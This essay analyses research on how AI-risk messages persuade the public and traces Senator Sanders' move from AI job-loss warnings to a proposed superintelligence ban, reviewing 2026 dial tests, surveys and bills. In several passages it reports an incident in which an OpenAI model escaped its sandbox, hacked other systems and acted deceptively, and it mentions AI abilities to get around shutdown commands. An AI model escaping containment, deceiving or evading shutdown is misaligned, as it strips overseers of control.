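Surveying an audience before and after a talk gives weaker evidence than an experiment with a control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes such a survey at a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. People who go to a talk on AI risk have chosen to hear the argument, and they may feel some pressure to report more worry afterwards. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to how a poster would affect a stranger.

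### What a real incident adds

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes an attempt to combine messages instead of choosing one. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines they like and dislike. Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026, in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

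The script began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then moved to future catastrophes and ended with six proposed policies. These included government tests of AI systems for risks, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for crises and more say for citizens over data centres.

In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a recent event it calls the Hugging Face incident, after the platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious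 reports that people stopped treating future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings lack a connection to something that has actually happened, and the incident may have worked by supplying one. If so, it supports their diagnosis but weakens their case for starting with jobs, because a campaigner could also make a safety message concrete by opening with the escaped model.

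Engagious didn't report trying that. It had assumed from the start that the script should establish credibility with present harms before turning to catastrophe, so the tests can't show whether the opening about jobs was necessary. Between rounds, it also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious had no control group and didn't publish the number of participants, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the incident. The tests record immediate reactions, which makes them better for developing a message than for measuring persuasion.

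Participants in the first round supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This fits national polls, in which large majorities support AI safety rules, and it suggests that campaigners can win support for such rules without convincing people to worry about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently or that companies would follow them.

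The second script prompted participants to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. How people imagine AI could affect how they hear a warning about it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people each read one of five short definitions of AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. Their understanding improved on average, and two of the definitions made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. One of these two said outright that AI lacks human-like awareness. A campaigner might use such a definition to stop people thinking of killer robots, but it could also make it harder to believe that a system would resist its operators. The pilot didn't test which of these happens, and it had no comparison group that read no definition.

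FrameWorks ran one of the larger research programmes on how to talk about AI. It studied 8,255 people, 7,867 of them in three persuasion experiments with a control group that read no message. But its messages all concerned bias, for example by comparing AI to an amplifier that turns up society's prejudices. The three experiments ran between July 2022 and March 2023, before ChatGPT's release or within a few months of it. Their results can't be applied to messages about jobs or extinction without new tests.

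### From agreement to action

Only Battiston and colleagues observed something close to political action. After the statements, participants could say whether they wanted to sign one of three Change.org petitions: an optimistic one, a pessimistic one about protecting workers, or a balanced one. Almost 43% said they would sign. At the end of the survey they got a link to the real petition, and about 3% of the sample signed it.

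Some of that gap probably arose because the polling company didn't allow the researchers to offer the link as soon as people said yes, as they had wanted to do. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about relying on what people say they will do, as the Seismic test had to.

The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign a petition by about three points, but the warning about jobs had no significant effect in either direction. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people, therefore doesn't hold for the jobs warning. That warning did make people more likely to want politicians to intervene, but it didn't make them think they were more likely to lose their own job. They seem to have responded to a problem facing the country that they expected somebody else to deal with.

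Battiston and colleagues could not match actual signatures to the statements people had read, so even their study links messages only to what people said they would do. There is less evidence about how safety messages affect action. Hoes and Gilardi included petition signing among their outcomes, but their article concentrates on beliefs.

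## Whether the politics of jobs helps or displaces limits on dangerous AI

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has campaigned for unions and higher wages throughout his career. In October 2025 his staff warned that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs, and less than a year later he proposed a ban on superintelligence. His focus on jobs did not crowd out concern about loss of control, and may have encouraged it. Crowding out should be likely in a politician so committed to labour, so his case is relevant, but one senator is weak evidence about Congress or the voters.

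### The jobs report

In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), Sanders' staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, more than half of the country's total. Their estimate includes the jobs of 47% of truck drivers, 64% of accountants, and 89% of fast food and counter workers.

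The staff got these numbers by asking ChatGPT. They took 15,638 tasks across 774 occupations from a federal database. They then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether technology could automate each task within ten years fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones. They then turned each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023.

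Suppose a job has two core tasks and one supplementary task, and the model rates one core task and the supplementary task as fully automatable by AI. If full automation counts as 1, none counts as 0, and core tasks count double, the score is (2 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 60%. If 100,000 people do the job and the score carries over directly, the method counts 60,000 jobs as lost.

The step from tasks to jobs is the weakest part of the method. An accountant who hands 60% of her tasks to AI might lose her job or take on more clients. The staff estimates that 40% of registered nurses' jobs, about 1.3 million, would disappear, but a hospital that automated its nurses' paperwork could have them see more patients instead. The method also leaves out the cost of the technology, legal barriers, customers who prefer dealing with a person, and any new jobs that AI creates.

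The ratings are also one language model's guesses about the next decade, and the staff reported no check of them against human experts. They acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result one potential future, but they still put the figure in the subtitle.

Their evidence from companies is better, though uneven. JPMorganChase spoke directly about jobs, telling investors it expected about 10% fewer operations staff over five years, even as the business grew by more than 25%. The staff's summary also quotes UnitedHealth Group as expecting that AI "will direct over half of our calls", but the full remark continues "to the best resource", so it seems to be about routing callers to the right person.

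The remedies include a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on automation, stronger unions and an end to tax breaks that favour machines over workers. Large companies would have to give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect at least 45% of the board. The staff also wanted guaranteed pensions, paid family leave and a ban on stock buybacks. Sanders had championed many of these for years, which fits Leicht's point that parties already have labour policies they can apply to AI.

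The report never discusses loss of control or extinction, though two passages come close. A table about layoffs and executive pay quotes Meta telling investors that its AI systems had begun "improving themselves" and that superintelligence was "now in sight". Sanders' staff also observed that software engineers are creating their own replacements, which could in turn create further replacements. The staff saw this as a source of more job losses, but people who worry about loss of control would see AI building better AI as one of the main ways it could happen.

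One of the staff's positions could still help with safety. They criticised the Trump administration for trying to stop states from regulating AI, and a state that keeps this power can pass safety laws as well as labour laws. Their own remedies would do much less for safety, because a company could give its workers 45% of the board seats and a four-day week and still train a model that nobody can control.

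### From jobs to superintelligence

Sanders travelled to California in February 2026 to discuss AI with industry leaders, and VTDigger (2026) reported that he focused particularly on working people and the economy. That month he also met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In a Senate speech on 25 February, he warned of mass unemployment, inequality and existential risk together (Gairola, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*). The timing alone can't show that the meeting with Yudkowsky and Soares changed his mind.

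A month later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put both concerns into one proposal. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions. On jobs, those laws would have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share AI companies' wealth with the public and make sure new data centres created union jobs. On safety, they would have to require the government to approve AI products before release, so that the products did not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Other conditions covered electricity bills, the climate and local consent.

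The approval rule applies only when a company releases a product, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. The moratorium would do more to slow development because companies would be limited to the data centres they already had, but they could still train new models in them.

Bundling the conditions also has a drawback. Even if Congress passed an excellent safety law, construction couldn't resume until Congress had also dealt with job displacement and electricity bills. Bundling could give safety advocates useful allies, or it could mean that nothing passes.

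That summer Sanders proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). This would compensate people for some of their losses from automation, but it could also make them less willing to support limits on AI, because they would have a reason to object to a pause that would shrink their payments.

On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas nevertheless announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The bill addresses loss of control much more directly than the moratorium does. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, including before release, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities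 such as getting around shutdown commands. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The summary contains no job protections, but the ban could still protect many jobs. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". An AI that could replace most office workers would probably meet that definition. Campaigners usually hope that concern about jobs will lead to limits on dangerous AI, but here a safety limit could protect jobs.

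The broad definition is also a weakness. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A law meant to stop a future danger could therefore cover products that people already use, which would make it harder to pass.

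Sanders connects the two causes by blaming the same people for both. His staff's jobs report was about "Big Tech oligarchs", and when he announced the ban he said that the future of humanity could not be left in such people's hands. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". McCoy similarly sees job loss and extinction risk as symptoms of unaccountable corporate power. The argument is politically persuasive, but giving workers ownership of the AI companies would not make a superintelligent system easier to control.

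On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He warned about "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", and *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that he also raised privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. But his greatest concern was humanity's future. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026), a preview of the speech, reported that he planned to cite extinction warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

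The declaration had no legal force, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. Gioino reports that the ban had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers and he is set to chair the HELP Committee. As chair, he will be able to hold hearings, but the committee mainly handles health, education, labour and pensions, so his formal power will be greatest on jobs and he will need other committees to advance the ban.

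### Two readings of Sanders' campaign

Sanders may have brought extinction risk to the attention of people whom safety groups had struggled to reach. Axios calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. He may also be unusually believable on the subject. Many on the left suspect that talk of extinction is a way of advertising AI, but a reader commenting on Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* argued that nobody thinks Sanders is trying to hype big technology companies. The reader also thought Sanders's attention to environmental concerns made him seem sincere to people already organising against AI.

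Other politicians have begun to follow Sanders. Curi writes that a ban is gaining support among rising progressives, including Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan. It is less clear that Sanders has changed the public's mind. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but they could have got that idea from the news, AI companies or films.

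Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer the week after the moratorium bill, was much less hopeful. He called safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Sanders had spoken at length about existential risk when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez had applied the word "existential" to immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim expected Sanders to hand her the leadership of the populist left, and asked whether safety would remain on its agenda. He also noted that safety advocates had clashed with progressives in primaries in North Carolina and California, and that the Sanders adviser Faiz Shakir had accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

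Hashim thought the moratorium bill itself was poor. It did not define "safe" or "effective", or set out how to reach an international treaty. He also quoted Leicht's warning that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe, so those groups will win when the two sides want different things.

The September bill weakens this criticism but doesn't refute it. Safety, previously one condition among many, is now the purpose of the whole bill, which also includes international agreements. Sanders' focus on jobs therefore did not displace his concern about loss of control. But Hashim was mainly concerned about who comes after Sanders, and the ban's House sponsor was Casar rather than Ocasio-Cortez. El-Sayed's support is a better sign, because it suggests that the idea might outlast Sanders' career. Hashim also conceded that populism might be the only way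 to get attention for existential risk.

### What worried voters and unions ask for

Even if voters come to AI politics through jobs, they may ask for policies that do little about loss of control. The survey that Battiston and colleagues ran in the United States, Germany and Italy gives some idea of what they want. Among people who read no political statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The survey offered nine policies and let people choose as many as they liked:

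- a minimum wage
- a universal income
- unemployment benefits
- lower taxes on labour
- education and workplace training
- a tax on firms that use robots
- tax credits and subsidies for innovation
- stronger regulation of AI and social media
- breaking up big technology monopolies

People who read a warning about job losses were clearly more likely to choose the robot tax than people who read an optimistic statement. Such a tax would make automation more expensive and might leave AI companies less money for new models, but a company could pay it and keep building more powerful systems.

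Most of the other options would do even less. Wages, benefits and training help people live with automation, while subsidies for innovation might speed it up. Breaking up large companies could leave each developer with fewer resources, or create more developers racing each other. Stronger regulation is the only option that might directly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it also mentions social media, so a person could choose it while thinking about children's phones. The survey didn't include a pause or safety tests among the options, so it can't show that worried workers would reject them.

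The petitions in the same study are more revealing, because signing one took some effort. Of the 320 people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, which matched a statement that promised to promote AI while protecting workers from it. Another 36% chose the petition about protecting workers.

Unions have made similar demands, and HELP Committee staff cite several examples from members of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won protection against losing their jobs to automation. Actors won limits on companies using their work to train generative AI. Video game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, got a commitment that AI would add to workers' abilities without harming them.

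These agreements govern how an employer uses AI, and a union has the power to enforce them because its members can strike. None of them limits what an AI company may build. Unions could still be allies on safety laws, as supporters of California's SB 1047 hoped the actors' union would be. But if negotiators offered a union strong protection at work in exchange for dropping limits on development, its leaders would have good reason to accept, because their members elected them to protect jobs.

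### The midterms and the new bills

Until recently, politicians barely talked about AI and work. Battiston and colleagues found little about it in the main parties' latest national election programmes in the three countries, or in their leaders' Facebook posts. They thought parties were probably right to wait, partly because earlier research had found that promises to protect workers from automation win less support than promises to protect them from immigration or offshoring.

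In the 2026 midterms, American candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. All three are harms that people can already see or easily imagine, the kind that Trippenbach and colleagues would have recommended emphasising.

The number of votes AI decided is less clear. Giella calls opposition to data centres a major driver of votes and reports that voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both accounts can be true if people voted against data centres on ballot measures but chose their senator for other reasons. The local victories also do little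 to prevent loss of control over AI, since a company that can't build in one county can often build in another.

The politics of jobs does not yet seem to be crowding out safety in Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and job protection isn't among the main provisions of any of them.

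The proposals differ in how much they would do about loss of control of AI. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but like the moratorium bill, it might not cover models that a company uses internally. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

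Candidates talked about jobs, household bills and children, and members of Congress then proposed safety rules. This is some evidence for spillover, because public anger about everyday harms may have made it safer for politicians to oppose AI companies. But the sequence could also be a coincidence, since AI companies' own warnings and the escape of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face incident gave Congress reasons to act that were unrelated to jobs.

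These bills also don't fully test Leicht's prediction that labour will take over the debate once many voters blame AI for unemployment, because they came before anything like that had happened. None of the three is law, and a strong bill would still need President Trump's signature. If layoffs rise while Congress is negotiating, members could drop the limits on AI development, keep a fund for displaced workers, and tell voters that they had dealt with AI.
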